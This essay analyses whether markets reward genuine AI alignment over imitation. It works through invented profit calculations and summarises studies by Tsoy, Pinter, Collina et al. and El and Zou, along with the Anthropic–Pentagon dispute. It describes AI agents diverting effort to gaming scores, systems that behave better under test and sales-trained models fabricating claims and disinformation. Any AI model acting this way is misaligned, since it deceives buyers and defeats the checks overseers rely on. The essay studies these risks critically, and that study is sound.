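According to Premise 6, a developer whose AI claims clerk stays honest when nobody is checking will earn more in a competitive market than a developer whose clerk only looks honest. Buyers already pay far more for closed models than for open ones, but the premise requires them to pay for alignment in particular.

Alignment is partly a credence good, meaning that buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using the product. An insurer can see some failures, such as an AI clerk paying the same claim twice, but will probably never learn about others. To the insurer, a caller who gives up on a valid claim after a discouraging conversation looks just like a caller who had no claim. Some failures also appear only in situations that haven't come up yet, so years of good service reveal little about them.

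### When imitation pays

Suppose insurers will pay an extra $4 a call for an AI clerk that seems trustworthy (all numbers here are invented). Making the clerk trustworthy costs the developer $2 a call. Giving it only a reassuring manner and good scores on well-known tests costs $0.50. If buyers discover the imitation, the developer earns no premium but has still spent the $0.50.

The honest developer always gets the premium, so its extra profit per call is

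$4.00 − $2.00 = $2.00.

Let q be the chance that buyers expose an imitation. The imitator gets the premium only if they don't, so its expected extra profit is

(1 − q) × $4.00 − $0.50 = $3.50 − $4.00 × q.

Honesty pays better when $2.00 is more than $3.50 − $4.00 × q. Rearranging gives $4.00 × q > $1.50, or q > 0.375. The honest developer therefore does better only if buyers expose more than 37.5% of imitations. In general, the condition is

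q > (cost of the real thing − cost of the imitation) ÷ premium.

A premium of $8 would halve the required exposure rate to 18.75%, because an imitator would have more to lose. If alignment research cut the cost of real trustworthiness to $1, the required rate would fall even more, to 12.5%.

Buyers' weak demand for explanations makes exposure less likely, since a buyer who never asks how a clerk reached its decisions will catch few bad ones. A developer may also imitate alignment without knowing it. If its tests reward a clerk for looking honest, the developer may sincerely advertise a dishonest one. The risk of exposure gives such a developer a reason to test more carefully, but can't deter a deception the developer doesn't know about.

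### Does the money reach the developer?

The developers in this example sell directly to insurers, but often another company rents the model and builds a product on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one provider that sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

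Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

The competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly at its rivals' expense, and it ignores what the rivals lose. Under Tsoy's formulas, two agencies would each have about 15% more safety data than the level that maximises the industry's profit, and five agencies would each have about 53% more. These figures assume that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, that the agencies'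 services are moderately similar, and that the provider leaves some of the training to them.

Each of the five agencies still has about 17% less safety data than each of the two, so this result supports premise 6 less than it seems to. Each of the five sells less, so it gains less from every accident it prevents. More competition can therefore reduce safety. Whether there are two agencies or five, they also invest less than would be best if customers' benefit from the service were counted.

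The provider's incentive is weaker, because it earns only a share of what its training saves the agencies. Suppose extra training costs $1 million and saves each of ten agencies $300,000, or $3 million in total. The provider does the training if it can bargain for half the savings ($1.5 million), but not if it can get only 30% ($900,000). The agencies would gladly cover the shortfall together, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. In the model, the provider also invests less when it charges by the token, as AI companies commonly do, than when it charges a flat subscription.

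Premise 6 is about competition between developers, which Tsoy treats only in a brief extension. Rival developers give the agencies better alternatives, so fees fall, but the amount of safety training stays the same. This competition lowers developers' profits without rewarding the safer ones. The extension also requires some obstacle to switching developers, since otherwise the developers would compete away all their profit.

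Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data. The agencies care about these errors because they have to pay when somebody notices one. If a chatbot misled customers in ways nobody ever discovered, an agency would have no reason to pay for a better one. The model therefore applies best to the part of alignment that buyers can judge, at least after using the system.

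### Good behaviour from misaligned AI

Competition might also make AI behave well when nobody has aligned it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent pursues the firm's profit but also a score that has no value to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent divides its capacity between useful work and the score, and the owner can't enforce a better division.

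Prices restrain the agents indirectly. When many of them divert capacity to raising their scores, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and since the agents care about profit, they put some of their capacity back into it. An agent that gives its score little enough weight may divert no capacity, in which case its behaviour looks perfect even though its goals are still misaligned.

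The restraint weakens when diversion endangers everyone. For instance, an agent's unauthorised actions might damage other firms' systems. In the model, more diversion makes a shared disaster more likely, and a disaster destroys income but not the agents' scores. As the danger grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more, which increases the danger.

The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one illustration, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and agents may divert either about 3% or about 87% of their capacity. The chance of disaster is around 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. An unstable state lies between them. Pinter chose these numbers to show that such different outcomes are possible. When he asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion,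 but AI models are not neutral sources on how much AI misbehaves.

Prices discipline an AI only if it already cares about the firm's profit. In the basic model, owners also take the agents' goals as given, so nobody earns anything by building a better-aligned agent. The model supports a claim about how misaligned AI might behave in a market, which is weaker than premise 6.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user can do well with several AIs even if none of them shares her goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to hers. The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's goals are for the patient to recover and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

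Suppose there are two drugs, and each AI scores a prescription by the patient's benefit, plus 10 points if the drug is its sponsor's. Each drug's average score across the two AIs is its benefit plus 5, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would. But if the best treatment is exercise, which nobody sponsors, it gets no extra points, and no weighting of the two AIs removes the bias against it.

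When the condition holds, competition discourages bad advice. Suppose the doctor tries every AI and then signs a contract with the one that serves her best. If they all served her badly, better advice would advance the AIs' goals on average, because the average of those goals matches hers. At least one developer would therefore gain by offering better advice and winning the contract. Collina and colleagues prove that once no developer can gain by changing its offer, the doctor does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI. They get similar results, under further assumptions, when the doctor consults all the AIs before each decision.

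The insurer could use this approach for anything it can measure in a trial. But the proof assumes that the buyer can work out how well each AI will serve her, which the buyer of a credence good cannot do. It also assumes that developers fix their AI's behaviour in advance, so it doesn't cover an AI that behaves better in the trial than afterwards.

Mixing AIs also doesn't remove flaws they all share. If every model on sale flatters its users, every mixture of them will too. In one experiment, Collina and colleagues had a language model with a handwritten prompt play the human, and used 100 rephrasings of that prompt as imperfect AIs. Over 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best mixture matched the "human" much better than any single AI did. But the rephrasings scatter around the original prompt, so their errors tend to cancel out, while models that companies train in similar ways may share errors.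 The researchers also compared AI answers with real people's answers to opinion polls, and a mixture again came closer than any single model across many questions.

Even if the theory works in practice, the developer of an aligned model gains little from it. A doctor who can get good advice by making biased AIs compete has less reason to pay extra for an unbiased one.

### What an AI learns from winning customers

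A developer can also respond to competition by training an AI directly on what customers choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University did this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

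GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A larger OpenAI model then checked the messages for deception. The second version gave these results:

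| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled after training. Three rounds of checking gave almost the same figures. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

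The evidence on sales is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise is also only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. In three rounds of checking, the rate was 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5% for the untrained Llama and 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.5% for the trained model, so the difference could easily be noise.

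El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Deceptive sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric again became more common, but disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average.

The simulated customers predicted real people's preferences well. When people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the simulated share. But neither group received the product. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A real customer who found that it wasn't might return the case and leave a bad review.

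The chance of exposure in this experiment was zero, so imitation was bound to be rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that real users may punish fabrications. The results are therefore most worrying where people rarely discover fabrications, as with political claims or news posts, and least worrying for watch cases. Exposure could also become rarer in shopping if people let AI assistants buy things for them based on descriptions.

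Developers sometimes refuse this kind of business. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

A large buyer may object to restrictions that a developer considers responsible. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

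Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

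The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling allows the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not to use other powers to punish the company for refusing.

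On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, but the September ruling stands until it does.

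This dispute is about what customers may use an AI for, which differs from alignment but overlaps with it. Alignment includes what society intends, and the supplier and the buyer disagreed about who should set society's limits. A government can reasonably say that elected officials and the law should decide what its military does, and it is also reasonable for a supplier to refuse to sell its product for some purposes. Competition gives the contract to whichever supplier accepts the buyer's terms, regardless of who is right.

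Besides losing Anthropic the contract, the dispute led to a designation that restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors more widely. Other developers may conclude that limits like Anthropic's are too expensive. Still, this is one case with a very unusual buyer, since an insurer that dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its business elsewhere.

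### Making imitation riskier

Repeat purchases make imitation riskier because an exposed developer also loses future sales. Suppose the invented clerk's contract comes up for renewal every year, with a 10% chance each year that it ends for some unrelated reason, and that an exposed imitator never earns the premium again. The honest developer can then expect ten years of the $2 profit, or $20 for each call it handles per year.

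The imitator's contract survives each year with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), so it lasts 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q) years on average. Its total expected profit is

($3.50 − $4.00 × q) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q).

This is below $20 when q is above about 6.8%. The honest developer now needs buyers to expose only about 7% of imitations a year, instead of 37.5%. But if the flaw is hidden so well that the chance of exposure is 1% a year, the imitator expects nearly $32 and still does better. Repeat purchases also can't protect anyone from a failure that is catastrophic the first time.

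Audits can directly raise the chance that an imitation is exposed. Suppose ordinary use exposes 10% of imitations and an independent audit catches half of the rest. Together they expose 55%, enough to make honesty profitable even without repeat purchases. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces total investment in safety, but if the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market or the firms may stop using the AI. These results assume perfect enforcement, which is hard to achieve when the system being audited may recognise a test.

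Firms can also pay to check their own AI, but in an extension of Pinter's model, this doesn't always make people better off. When every firm checks more, useful production and wages both rise. Useful AI work then earns less profit, and the agents go back to diverting some of their capacity. People can gain if all firms move a little spending from AI capacity to checking, since that also reduces the risk of a shared disaster. A single firm has less reason to do this, because most of the reduction in risk benefits others.

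Liability adds a penalty for imitators. If an exposed developer must pay a penalty as well as losing the premium, honesty pays better in a one-off sale when

q > $1.50 ÷ ($4.00 + penalty).

With a penalty of $11 a call, exposing one imitation in ten is enough. Liability can also make a developer count harm to people who aren't its customers, such as the insurer's callers.

Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms that deploy AI to its developer changes nobody's profits or safety investment, because the developer charges higher fees to compensate. Adding new liability increases safety when more training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable, which can reduce investment in safety. Liability is also limited by a company's assets. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it.

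A liability insurer would also have a reason to look for problems, since it pays when the AI fails. It could charge careful developers less, and it would see claims from many users. Suppose an AI clerk makes a serious mistake in one call out of 10,000. A firm that handles 1,000 calls a year will usually see no such mistake, but an insurer that covers 100 such firms can expect to see ten a year and may notice a pattern that no single client could.

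Insurance works best for failures that happen often and independently. An insurer can pay its claims because most of its clients don't have a disaster in the same year. If thousands of firms run the same model, one flaw could harm them all at once, and the insurer would have to limit its cover or exclude that risk.
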